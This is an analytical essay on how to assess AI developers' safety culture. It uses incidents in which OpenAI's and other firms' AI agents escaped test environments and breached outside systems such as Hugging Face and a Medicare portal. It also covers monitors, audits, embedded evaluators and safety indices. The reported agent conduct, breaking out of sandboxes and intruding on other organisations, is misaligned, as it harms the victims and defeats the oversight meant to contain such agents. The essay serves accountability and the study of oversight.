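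In OpenAI's favour, it first planned a two-day visit, then twice invited the investigators back when they needed more data, and they found its researchers open and helpful. But their findings provide almost no evidence about OpenAI's culture, because their job wasn't to ask why staff let the test continue on 27 June. An assessor who reads that independent experts investigated the incident could easily assume, wrongly, that they also inspected OpenAI's management, and give the company credit for it.

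Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) asks why OpenAI restricted the scope and why it didn't stop the tests after finding the message board. METR has since proposed better terms for such investigations. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks investigators should be able to run the models, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. Most of this access would help explain why a model misbehaved, but to judge the culture, investigators would also need the on-call records and interviews with the people who made the decisions.

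Legal cases may produce that evidence. Axios reports that Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI and that other states have asked it to preserve internal documents. But prosecutors choose documents to win a case, so an assessor should read OpenAI's reply as carefully as the complaint.

### What changed, and what happened in September

An assessor should separate changes that a company has made from those it has promised. Part of OpenAI's technical report is labeled "Changes made", but most of that part describes work that is planned or still under way. For example, the company "is developing" rules for which warnings staff must escalate, and "will identify" which teams must respond.

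Other changes were already in force by late August. OpenAI required monitors that read agents' reasoning in all training and tests where a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For the most severe alerts, it expected staff to pause the activity unless they could confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. Infobae reports that Altman said OpenAI also moved a quarter of its product engineers to safety work. He called this a "sprint", which suggests it was temporary, so an assessor should ask when the engineers went back. The company also paused some of its training.

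The 30-minute rule is particularly useful because outsiders can compare it with a later incident. On 20 September, another agent got out of a training environment. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* summarises the state's account, in which OpenAI detected the problem within minutes but the training run continued for another two hours. If this is accurate, OpenAI detected the problem much faster than in July, when the agents had been on the internet for eleven days before the alert that exposed them, but it was still slow to stop the run. The delay may not have broken the rule, which covers only the most severe alerts and depends on when staff received one.

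On both 27 June and 20 September, OpenAI seems to have noticed a problem and let the work continue. These two cases, one of them still an allegation, support the judgement that, at least until September, OpenAI was better at detecting and investigating its failures than at stopping work when warned. They are not enough for a finding as broad as the one against Microsoft. The next incident will be a good test of whether that judgement of OpenAI still holds.

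### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 OpenAI's agents gained access to a portal belonging to Medicare, the US health insurance programme mainly for older people. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the government on 10 September.

| Incident | From the start of the intrusion to the company's discovery | From discovery to telling those affected | 
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 2023 | About a month, after a customer warned it | Microsoft's first affected customer already knew |
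| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 9 days | Same day |
| OpenAI and Medicare | Between one and three months | Between 10 and 40 days |

The ranges for Medicare are wide because they depend on the exact days in June and August. Even the shortest possible delay in telling the government is much longer than the delay in telling Hugging Face. OpenAI may have needed time to confirm what had happened, especially if it was searching months of old records and finding many false alarms. But a company can tell a victim that it is still investigating. An assessor should ask which day in August OpenAI found the access, who decided when to tell the government, and what they were waiting for.

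If nobody outside OpenAI knew about the access in August, managers were free to choose when to disclose it, which makes the Medicare case better evidence of the company's habits than the Hugging Face case.

Companies may also have no legal duty to report some of these incidents. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, points out that European rules may not cover the model OpenAI blames for the attack, which it used only internally. A prompt report deserves more credit when the law doesn't require one.

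### Breaches at Anthropic, Meta and Google

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. Reuters reported a fourth incident in September. Meta and Google have also disclosed breaches during tests.

Anthropic's announcement came nine days after OpenAI's, and Meta's followed within weeks. Perhaps both companies searched their old records after seeing what had happened at OpenAI. That would be a good response, although it would mean that an intrusion at Anthropic had gone unnoticed for about three months. A less flattering explanation is that both companies already knew and did not want to be the first to disclose. An assessor should ask when each company began its search, which would help show which explanation is right.

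These cases also make the incident at OpenAI weaker evidence about what is distinctive in its culture. Several leading companies let their models reach outside systems during tests, so the whole industry may have been careless about test environments. Microsoft, by contrast, looked bad partly because its competitors had better controls. Differences in how the AI companies responded are more useful for comparing them, and the six questions apply to all of them. For Anthropic, it would be most useful to know who noticed the wrong configuration and whether anyone had raised it before April.

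### Why a company that looks harder can seem worse

Ranking companies' security cultures by incident count can put them in the wrong order. If Company A monitors its agents closely and publishes everything it finds, and Company B does neither, Company A may report more incidents even though its security culture is stronger.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents that happen | 10 | 40 |
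| Share that the company detects | 90% | 20% |
| Incidents it knows about | 9 | 8 |
| Share of those that it publishes | 100% | 50% |
| Incidents the public hears of | 9 | 4 |

Company B has four times as many incidents as Company A, but Company A looks more than twice as bad. If investors and journalists punish Company A for this, its managers will learn to look less closely for incidents.

An assessor with access can correct the figures by estimating how many incidents each company misses. Suppose testers stage 20 escapes at each company without warning the monitoring teams, and A catches 18 while B catches 4. Dividing the incidents each company knows about by its detection rate gives an estimated total of 9 ÷ 0.9 = 10 for A and 8 ÷ 0.2 = 40 for B. These estimates are rough because each rests on only 20 staged escapes. The 95% confidence intervals for the detection rates imply about 9 to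 13 incidents at A and 18 to 140 at B, so B is still clearly worse. The method assumes that staged escapes are as hard to spot as real ones. If they are easier, both totals will be too low.

Another way to estimate the total number of incidents is to compare two independent searches of the same period. Suppose a company's monitors found 30 incidents and auditors searching the records found 20, of which 15 were also on the company's list. The monitors caught 15 of the auditors' 20, or 75%, which suggests a total of about 30 ÷ 0.75 = 40. The true number will be higher if both searches tend to miss the same subtle cases.

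An assessor without access can at least avoid the most misleading comparisons of incident counts. California says that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but had made only 27 incidents public by the time of the lawsuit. If that is right and both figures count the same kind of event, the public had heard of about a third of them. IBTimes UK adds that the larger figure doesn't mean 80 successful attacks. Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, citing Fortune, puts the number of incidents across leading developers at more than 100. These figures don't establish that OpenAI causes most of the industry's incidents, because investigators questioned OpenAI closely after a famous attack, and other companies might report more if questioned as thoroughly.

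The number of incidents also depends on how much testing a company does. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack, and a company that runs a tenth as many will probably have fewer escapes even if it is equally careless. Where companies publish the figures, an assessor should compare incidents per million hours of agent activity. Counting incidents by when they happened rather than when they were disclosed also helps, because a company that searches its old records will otherwise appear to have a sudden crisis.

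Cutting back on monitoring distorts the number of incidents a company reports more easily than the share it finds before its victims do. A company that turns off its monitors will report fewer incidents, but outsiders will discover a larger share of those that become public.

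## Assessing a company from the inside

An assessor with access to a company can look for alarms that never became public incidents and warnings that were never shared outside a team. The biggest gain is that the assessor can choose the evidence instead of accepting what the company offers. Suppose a company is supposed to run a safety test before each internal use of a new model, but skips it one time in ten. If managers pick thirty files to show the assessor, all thirty will probably be complete. If the assessor picks thirty at random from the full log, there is a 96% chance that at least one shows a skipped test. The assessor should also check the log against a record that someone else keeps, such as computing bills, because people who skip a test may also leave that use of the model out of the log.

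Comparing board papers with what engineers knew shows whether information about problems reaches the directors, which outsiders can't see. The assessor starts with a problem that engineers wrote about, then finds every document that mentioned it on the way up to the board. For example, the engineers might have written that a monitor missed six of twenty staged escapes, while their manager's summary calls the monitoring "strong, with some gaps" and the board paper says that monitoring is in place. Nobody has lied, but the directors had no way of knowing how often the monitor failed.

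Interviews can explain how that happened. When METR reviewed an Anthropic risk report, it used internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. To judge culture, an assessor should also choose junior staff at random and interview them without a manager or company lawyer present. Questions about particular events, such as the last time a test result delayed something, are harder to rehearse for than questions about values. The assessor can also sit in on meetings where test results are discussed and watch how others respond to the person who brings bad news.

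### BP's refineries

In March 2005, an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people. BP then set up an eleven-member panel, chaired by the former US secretary of state James Baker, to examine safety at its five US refineries. Over more than a year, the panel surveyed the workforce, conducted more than 700 interviews and sent technical experts to the sites.

*The Report of the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel* (2007) concluded that BP had mistaken improving injury rates for evidence that it was preventing fires, explosions and leaks. A refinery can have fewer falls and hand injuries while inspections of its pressure vessels become overdue, and the panel found overdue inspections. Managers also had a better opinion of the safety culture than operators and maintenance workers did. BP combined information from different sites as it moved up the company, so directors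 learned little about any one refinery.

BP agreed to carry out the panel's recommendations and appointed a panel member to monitor progress for five years. The results were mixed. In 2009 the US workplace safety regulator proposed fines of $87 million, then a record, because BP had not fixed hazards at Texas City. In 2010 the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded while drilling for BP and killed eleven people, though the panel had looked only at refineries, not offshore drilling.

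BP had also been warned before the Texas City explosion. According to the US Chemical Safety Board, consultants who surveyed the refinery's workers reported in January 2005 that the workers had an exceptional fear of dying on the job. The assessment was accurate, but it didn't prevent the explosion two months later.

### Boeing

After two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people, Congress ordered an independent review of the company's safety culture. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) appointed 24 experts, who read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing's documents, drew on seven surveys, and conducted over 250 interviews at six sites. Their *Expert Panel Review Report* (2024) contains 27 findings and 53 recommendations.

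Boeing's written safety management procedures followed international and FAA standards, but an outsider who read only those procedures would have missed several problems. The interviews showed that many employees didn't understand their part in the system, and that senior managers saw the culture differently from everyone else. Some of the engineers who check designs on the FAA's behalf doubted that they could report a concern without retaliation.

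About seven weeks before the panel published its report, part of the fuselage of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX blew out in flight. The FAA limited production and gave Boeing 90 days to write an improvement plan that took account of the panel's findings. Boeing also replaced its chief executive that year. The accident would have forced many of these changes anyway, so it is hard to say how much the panel achieved.

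### Nuclear sites

The US nuclear regulator can require a poorly performing plant to have outsiders assess its safety culture. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a hole the size of a football in the reactor's steel lid. The regulator's published performance indicators for the plant had been green, the best rating. The plant stayed shut for two years, and when it reopened the regulator ordered annual outside assessments of its safety culture for five years. In 2010 staff found cracks in the replacement lid during a planned shutdown and repaired them. Finding the cracks is consistent with a better safety culture, but by then everyone also knew to check the lid.

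The method used to assess a safety culture can affect what the assessment finds, as a case at Hanford, in Washington State, shows. The US Department of Energy was building a plant there to treat radioactive waste, and a senior engineer alleged that he had lost his position for raising technical problems. The department's first review, in 2010, found that most staff felt comfortable raising concerns. A separate federal safety board then interviewed 45 witnesses, examined more than 30,000 pages of documents, and concluded in 2011 that the project's safety culture was flawed. The department's next review combined a survey with interviews, focus groups and observation, and reported in 2012 that many staff were reluctant to raise concerns and some feared retaliation. A follow-up in 2014 still found weaknesses.

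### How to read a staff survey

Surveys reach more people than interviews, but only if people reply. Suppose 400 of a company's 1,000 employees answer, and 320 of them (80%) agree that they can speak up. The figure for the whole staff could be anywhere from 32%, if none of the other 600 would have agreed, to 92%, if all of them would have.

The company may quote a margin of error of about three percentage points, but that calculation assumes the 400 were a random sample, when in fact staff chose whether to reply. The full range is as wide as the share of staff who didn't reply, here 60 points. If 900 people had replied with the same 80% agreement, the range would be 72% to 82%, and the company would pass the *AI Safety Index*'s 70% benchmark whatever the rest thought. With 80% agreement, a pass is certain only if at least 87.5% of staff reply.

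The extremes are unlikely, and an assessor with access can narrow the range by following up with people who did not reply. Suppose the assessor picks 50 of those 600 at random, all of them agree to a confidential interview, and 30 say they can speak up. The best estimate for the whole company is then 68%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 60% to 76%. To allow this follow-up without breaking anonymity, an outside survey firm has to record who replied separately from what they said.

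All these figures assume honest answers. If half of the respondents who are afraid to speak up hide it, 80% agreement on the form means only 60% really agree, and the bottom of the original range drops from 32% to 24%. Staff will reasonably doubt a promise of anonymity if the form asks for their team, grade and years of service, which together may identify one person.

Breaking survey results down by team can change how they are interpreted more than anything else. In this invented example, the totals are the same 400 replies and 80% agreement.

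| Group | Staff | Replies | Agree | Possible range for the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, support and administration | 500 | 250 (50%) | 225 (90%) | 45% to 95% |
| Research and product | 400 | 130 (33%) | 85 (65%) | 21% to 89% |
| Safety and security | 100 | 20 (20%) | 10 (50%) | 10% to 90% |

The good average comes mostly from people who are unlikely to notice a dangerous model. Twenty replies from the safety and security group are too few to support firm conclusions, but an assessor should ask why four in five of its members didn't answer. Breaking results down by group also makes people easier to identify, so the survey firm should hide results for very small groups. Results by seniority are also useful because managers at both BP and Boeing thought more highly of the culture than their staff did.

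### An internal audit function

An internal audit function is permanent, unlike a panel, which disbands after a year or so. It is independent of senior managers and reports to the board on how well the company manages its risks. Schuett (2023) explains in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that when the chief risk officer reports on the level of risk, the head of internal audit can tell the board whether the method behind that report can be trusted.

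Schuett gives an example of where assessing a company from the inside would matter. To avoid an expensive pause, staff could follow the letter of the safety framework but not its purpose. Auditors could discover this by attending meetings, interviewing people and reading documents. They could also receive reports from whistleblowers who don't trust their managers.

In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) compare audits of models, of the systems around them (such as access controls and monitoring), and of governance. They judge that model audits give the most direct evidence of danger but go out of date fastest, because models and methods of attack keep changing. Findings from governance audits stay current longer, and these audits interfere least with releases. For sensitive information, they favour an in-house head of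 audit who brings in outside specialists and gives each only the access they need. They base these judgements on reasoning because they had no record of internal audit at AI companies to measure.

Schuett accepts that internal audit slows work down, that managers can capture it, and that it depends on auditors who can recognise bad practice. The last problem is serious in AI, where experts still disagree about what good practice is. The usual protection against capture is for the board to appoint, pay and dismiss the head of audit, and to meet that person without executives present. An assessor can test whether this protection works by asking for the last audit finding that senior managers disliked and the board's response to it.

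### Outside audits in Illinois and the White House accord

Illinois's SB 315 requires annual audits from 2028. A yearly audit suits board powers and reporting lines, which change slowly, better than it suits models. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major releases come about every 110 days, so a company could release three more models before the auditors return. An assessor reading an audit should first check which dates and models it covers, then who chose the auditor and whether the auditor interviewed staff or only read policies.

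The White House Accord on Super Intelligence took effect sooner but is weaker. On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI promised to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, and according to NDTV Profit nobody can enforce it in court.

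Its wording may also leave companies a lot of room in how they comply. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes a pledge to work with "independent external auditors or evaluators". An auditor checks whether something meets criteria set in advance, while an evaluator may only test a model, and Schuett notes that METR doesn't consider itself an auditor. On Anthropic's reading, a company could therefore keep the promise without anyone auditing how it makes decisions. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI has already presented its own programme of outside assessments as supporting its commitments under the accord.

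The board committee is easier to check. An assessor can ask each of the six companies who sits on the committee, whether it can stop a release, and whether the auditor reports to it directly or through management.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Outside evaluators used to test a finished model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that these tests miss risks that depend on a company's procedures and norms, such as how staff respond when a model does something worrying. Apollo, which tests models for deception, is one of the organisations that now work inside a company.

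In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving embedded evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. Their role would include checking whether the company keeps its safety commitments. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published nine days after Amodei's commitment, recommended continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and a clear way to escalate concerns.

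Anthropic announced its terms with METR on 15 October, and OpenAI followed on 16 November with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Anthropic's terms are fairly generous, although Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that both companies had earlier sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The table compares the two best-documented arrangements. It draws on Reuters, Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

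| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Subject | Risks, incidents and the company's practices | Whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' safeguards |
| Access | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have | Models, data and code relevant to agreed claims |
| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged material, model architecture | Whatever OpenAI withholds for security, technical or intellectual property reasons |
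| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information with METR as they would with a colleague | Staff whom OpenAI has approved; Apollo can suggest others |
| Publication | No veto; narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public | Independent conclusions; OpenAI can limit the evidence published with them |

METR's position at Anthropic is much closer to what an assessment of culture needs than the positions outside groups have at OpenAI. Apollo studies how models behave, so it could do excellent work at OpenAI and still learn little about whether engineers are afraid of their managers. Transluce is examining OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. METR sets its own priorities at OpenAI, but only within a single large training run.

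Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, who founded an AI safety research group, as saying that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees. None can read the company's internal Slack messages, where an assessor could see what staff said before they knew anyone was looking. OpenAI replied that no standards for this work exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) praises the choice of partners and notes that OpenAI acted voluntarily, but concludes, correctly on the published terms, that the arrangement falls short of Altman's promise.

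OpenAI had also dismissed three employees who worked on safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, and now accuses the company of quietly retreating from Altman's promise. An assessor should find out why OpenAI dismissed them before drawing a conclusion. Whatever the reason, staff may now be more careful about what they tell evaluators.

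The label "embedded evaluator" is a poor guide to a person's rights. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, and only METR has the highest. SecureBio, which is reviewing the biological and chemical weapons chapter of a risk report, is in the lowest and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. It is also early to judge the results. Apollo didn't say when its four months would start. Even if they began on the day of the announcement, they would run until mid-March 2027.

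### Ties between evaluators and companies

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges adds that METR is too small for the job and that Anthropic can revoke METR's authority at any time. He wrote this a month before Anthropic published its terms. The right to publish without a veto answers part of his objection, but not his point that Anthropic can end the arrangement.

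An evaluator who hopes to come back has a reason to be polite even if nobody applies pressure. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations, has written a standard for independence called AEF-1. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the standard doesn't cover recent employment or pending job offers, and can't stop a company from using future access to influence evaluators. The temptations can be large. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused. That refusal is to its credit, but few evaluators will ever face such a large offer, and assessors can't assume that all of them would refuse it.

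Accountants' rules on independence would help, but the field is small, and applying them in full might disqualify many of its evaluators. More practical rules would require evaluators to disclose past jobs and close relationships, and ban them from negotiating for work at a company while they assess it and for a year afterwards. Contracts should run for a fixed term that the company can't cut short because it dislikes a finding. Eventually a regulator could choose the evaluators, as regulators already do with the examiners who work inside large banks.

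### Who pays

Anthropic pays Accenture, another of its evaluators, directly. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. It also notes that a group of evaluators has published an open letter against embedding anyone at a company with which they have other significant business. Accenture might lose far more by upsetting Anthropic than it earns from the evaluation. An assessor should ask for the value of the whole relationship, not just the fee.

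BP paid for the Baker Panel, which still criticised BP's leaders. But the panel's members had made their reputations in other careers, had only one report to write, and weren't hoping for a second contract. Evaluators who expect to work in the industry for decades are in a weaker position to criticise the companies that pay them.

Some nonprofits plan to use their own money, which removes the fee, but Bak-Coleman objects that an evaluator's donors may still hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. The best remedy is probably a levy on all frontier companies, which a regulator or an independent fund would distribute. Until a levy exists, companies should pay in advance, and evaluators should publish the amount and their donors' relevant holdings.

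### What evaluators can't publish

Companies have good reasons to keep some details secret, but readers can't tell whether a redaction was necessary or just convenient for the company. OpenAI has agreed not to request redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the redacted material affects its conclusions.

A stricter limit applies to what employees say. According to the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo can't publish information from these conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. That rule is sensible for checking a claim about a training run but would be a poor one for assessing culture. If fifteen of twenty engineers privately said they were afraid to delay a launch, an assessor should be able to publish that without the company's confirmation.

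The complete report should go to someone who can act on it, such as the board's safety committee and, where the law allows, a regulator. The public version should list what the evaluators asked for but didn't get. To protect the people they interview, evaluators should report patterns without names and should not give their notes to the company.

### Staff who know they are being watched

People behave better in front of an assessor. A manager who rarely invites objections may do so at a meeting the assessor attends, and staff may have rehearsed their answers. Documents written before anyone planned the assessment are the hardest evidence to stage. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify the developer's own safety claims, and the same approach works for claims about culture. If managers say that anyone can delay a launch,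 the assessor can ask for a list of every delay in the past year and who requested it.

Long stays also help, because few people can keep up a performance every day for months while shipping a product. The assessor should choose which meetings to attend at short notice and interview people who missed the briefing on how to deal with evaluators. It also helps to compare behavior before and after the assessor's arrival. If staff reported two problems a month before the assessor arrived in October and twelve a month afterwards, some of the improvement may be real, but the assessor should return some time after the evaluation ends and count again.

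## Combining the evidence and following it over time

By now an assessor may have record sheets on the directors, a staff survey, several incident reports and an evaluator's findings, and some of these will conflict. The Future of Life Institute combines such evidence by asking experts for grades, while SaferAI scores documents against fixed criteria. An assessor can also start with a probability that the company is ready and update it as evidence arrives. Only this last method gives a judgement about readiness for a stated level of capability, though the published ratings can supply some of the evidence.

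### Expert grades

For the *AI Safety Index*, the Future of Life Institute collects evidence on 37 indicators in six domains. Its staff compile the evidence and the companies' survey answers and send them to a panel, which had seven members in summer 2026. Each panel member gives letter grades in the domains they know best. The institute turns the letters into numbers (4.0 for an A, 3.0 for a B and 0 for an F, with adjustments for plus and minus), averages them within each domain, then averages the six domain scores.

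Anthropic scored highest in that edition with 2.66 (C+), followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01 (both C). Meta got a D+, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

The Index's overall grade is a poor measure of readiness because every domain counts equally, including one that covers matters such as watermarking and user privacy. An assessor who wants a single grade from the Index should use the one for Existential Safety, the domain most relevant to readiness, which covers preparation for extreme risks from future systems. Anthropic and OpenAI got a D+ in that domain, Google DeepMind a D, and the other six companies an F.

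Panel members decide for themselves how much each indicator counts within a domain, so they can respond to something that a fixed list would miss. But outsiders often can't tell why a grade changed, because the institute keeps individual grades confidential. For example, one reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat from its pause pledge had undermined safety frameworks throughout the industry, but Anthropic's grade for its own framework still rose from C+ to B- between Winter 2025 and Summer 2026. The panel may have given more weight to other parts of the new version, such as outside reviews of the company's risk reports.

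A company can also object to the standard. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* includes Mistral's objection, after it came last, that the Index doesn't suit how it develops models. Mistral lets users download and modify its models, so it has less control over them after release. But it could still publish a safety framework, and it hasn't done so.

### Fixed criteria

Stelling and colleagues divided their 65 criteria into four equally weighted groups: risk identification, risk analysis, risk treatment, and governance. They scored each company's framework on each criterion from 0% (not mentioned) to 100%. At least two researchers checked every score, and the study gives the reasoning for all 780. A reader who disagrees with a score can change it and recalculate the total, which nobody outside the institute can do with the Index.

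Anthropic scored 34%, OpenAI 33%, the Emirati company G42 24%, Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. The median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%. A framework that matched the best company on every criterion would score 54%.

The one-point gap between Anthropic and OpenAI is too small to matter. Raising a company's score on one criterion of average weight from 50% to 75% adds about 0.4 points to its total, so three such increases for OpenAI would put it ahead. The researchers also disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came third.

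The scores cover only written promises, as Stelling and colleagues point out, so a company could score well for defining a capability threshold and then set it too high to catch a dangerous model. It could also break its promises. xAI committed in its framework to sharing test results, but it released Grok 4 without a model card, the document that would normally contain them.

Raters who look at different evidence can rank companies differently. Meta is slightly ahead of Google DeepMind in the SaferAI study because Meta's framework describes threats in more detail and makes firmer commitments. Google DeepMind is well ahead in the Index, which also covers research and conduct.

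### Updating a probability

A likelihood ratio compares how likely a piece of evidence would be from a ready company and from an unready one.

likelihood ratio = chance of the evidence if the company is ready ÷ chance of the evidence if it is unready

A ratio above 1 is evidence of readiness, and a ratio below 1 is evidence against it. If the ratio is exactly 1, the assessor has learned nothing. To use the ratio, the assessor first converts a probability *p* into odds, which are *p* ÷ (1 − *p*). A probability of 30% is odds of 0.3 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.43. Then:

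new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Dividing the new odds by the new odds plus 1 turns them back into a probability.

Suppose an assessor is 30% confident that a company is ready for models that can break into well-defended networks on their own. During the year, the company appoints a respected safety researcher to its board's safety committee and gets a good result in an anonymous staff survey. Then its AI agents break into another firm's systems, and that firm notices before the company does. The figures in the table are invented.

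| Evidence | Chance if ready | Chance if unready | Ratio | Odds afterwards | Confidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | | | | 0.43 | 30% |
| Appointment | 30% | 20% | 1.5 | 0.64 | 39% |
| Good survey result | 56% | 40% | 1.4 | 0.90 | 47% |
| Break-in that the victim finds first | 10% | 40% | 0.25 | 0.23 | 18% |

The appointment and the survey together raise confidence by 17 points, and the break-in lowers it by more than that. The order of the events doesn't affect the final figure.

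One objection is that nobody has the data to estimate these chances, so the result looks far more precise than it is. The assessor can partly address this by using ranges. If the ratio could be anywhere from 1 to 2 for the appointment, 1.2 to 1.7 for the survey and 0.1 to 0.5 for the break-in, the final confidence is between 5% and 42%. The assessor can still say that the company is probably not ready, but can't defend a figure of exactly 18%. The result also depends on the starting point, since an assessor who began at 50% would end at 34% instead of 18%.

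An assessor who simply calls the appointment "encouraging" is also guessing how often unready companies make such appointments, but readers can't see the guess. If assessors write down their estimates, two who disagree can see which estimate they disagree about.

### One fact counted three times

The assessor can multiply ratios only if the pieces of evidence are independent, meaning that among equally ready companies, one piece doesn't make another more likely. Suppose the company announces the appointment in September, describes its stronger committee in a new safety framework in October, and gets a better governance grade from an expert panel in December. Applying the ratio of 1.5 to each would raise the assessor's estimate from 30% to 59%, although the appointment alone justifies 39%.

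The same mistake has an even larger effect with bad news. If the assessor counts the break-in three times, for the company's own report, a lawsuit and a lower grade, confidence falls from 47% to about 1%. Counting it once would lower confidence to 18%.

The assessor can solve this by asking how likely each new piece of evidence was, given what they already knew. Almost any panel might raise a grade after such an appointment, whether or not the company was ready, so the better grade has a likelihood ratio close to 1. In practice, the assessor can group evidence that comes from the same fact and give each group one ratio. A lawsuit gets its own ratio only for what it adds, such as proof that managers had ignored a warning.

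For its Safety Frameworks domain, the Future of Life Institute's published rating uses SaferAI's indicators and draws on its evidence, though the institute's own panel does the grading. If both organizations rate Anthropic's framework highest, an assessor should not treat their agreement as independent confirmation, because they are judging much the same evidence.

### How to read a change in the Index

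The table compares scores from the last two editions for the eight companies that appear in both. The earlier scores come from the Future of Life Institute's Winter 2025 edition.

| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Change | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | −0.01 | Both times |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | −0.03 | Both times |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | −0.07 | Both times |
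| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | −0.52 | Winter only |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | −0.24 | Both times |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | +0.22 | Summer only |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | −0.55 | Neither time |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | −0.11 | Neither time |

OpenAI's grade fell from C+ to C because its score slipped just below 2.3, the value of a C+. The score fell by 0.03, as it would if one of five reviewers grading a single domain marked OpenAI a full letter lower. The panel also changed between editions, with Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Jessica Newman leaving and Robert Trager joining. The drop is therefore practically no evidence that the company got worse. The Summer 2026 report is also inconsistent about the grade, giving a C in the scorecard and a C+ in the text.

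Anthropic's total score barely changed, but its grade changed in all six domains. The grade fell from B to C+ for risk assessment and from A- to B+ for information sharing, and rose in the other four.

xAI's fall from a D to an F is too large to blame on one reviewer. It has several possible causes, and the published figures put limits on some of them.

The two new indicators, on major safety incidents and military use, can account for little of the 0.52 points. Both belong to the Current Harms domain, where xAI had an F in both editions. An F is a score below 0.7 and each domain is a sixth of the total, so this domain can account for at most 0.12 points.

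The missing survey reply probably explains more. xAI's grades fell most in governance (D to F) and information sharing (C to D). The survey asks about whistleblowing, which is part of governance, and answering the survey is one of the information-sharing indicators.

But some companies' scores fell even though their survey status hadn't changed. DeepSeek fell slightly further than xAI, and Z.ai also went from a D to an F for governance. The six companies whose status stayed the same fell by 0.17 points on average, though DeepSeek accounts for more than half of that. The panel may have become stricter with weaker companies, or these companies may not have kept up with what reviewers now expect. Subtracting that average leaves roughly 0.35 points of xAI's fall, and the figures can't show how much of this came from not answering the survey and how much from real deterioration.

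Changes in rank need similar care. In Winter 2025, only 0.19 points separated xAI in fourth place from Alibaba Cloud in eighth, so a small change in score could move a company several places.

The Future of Life Institute could make its trends much easier to read by also publishing the average grades, excluding Current Harms, from the six reviewers who served on both panels. On 2 December 2026 its website still listed the Summer 2026 edition as the latest, although the previous winter edition had come out in December. When the next edition appears, readers should compare the panel, indicators and survey replies before they compare the scores.

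Score changes under fixed criteria are easier to trace because they come from the wording of the frameworks. Stelling and colleagues lowered xAI's scores after it replaced "would" with "may" in several commitments, and Google DeepMind's after it replaced the names of three councils that oversaw safety with "appropriate governance function". The companies' actual procedures may not have changed, but outsiders can now hold them only to weaker commitments.

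### Keeping a dated log

xAI's draft framework of February 2025 contained specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities. According to Stelling and colleagues, Grok 4, which xAI released that July, exceeded the draft's thresholds in tests of hacking ability. The final framework, published in August, no longer contained them. An assessor who had seen only the final version wouldn't have known that there was anything to ask about.

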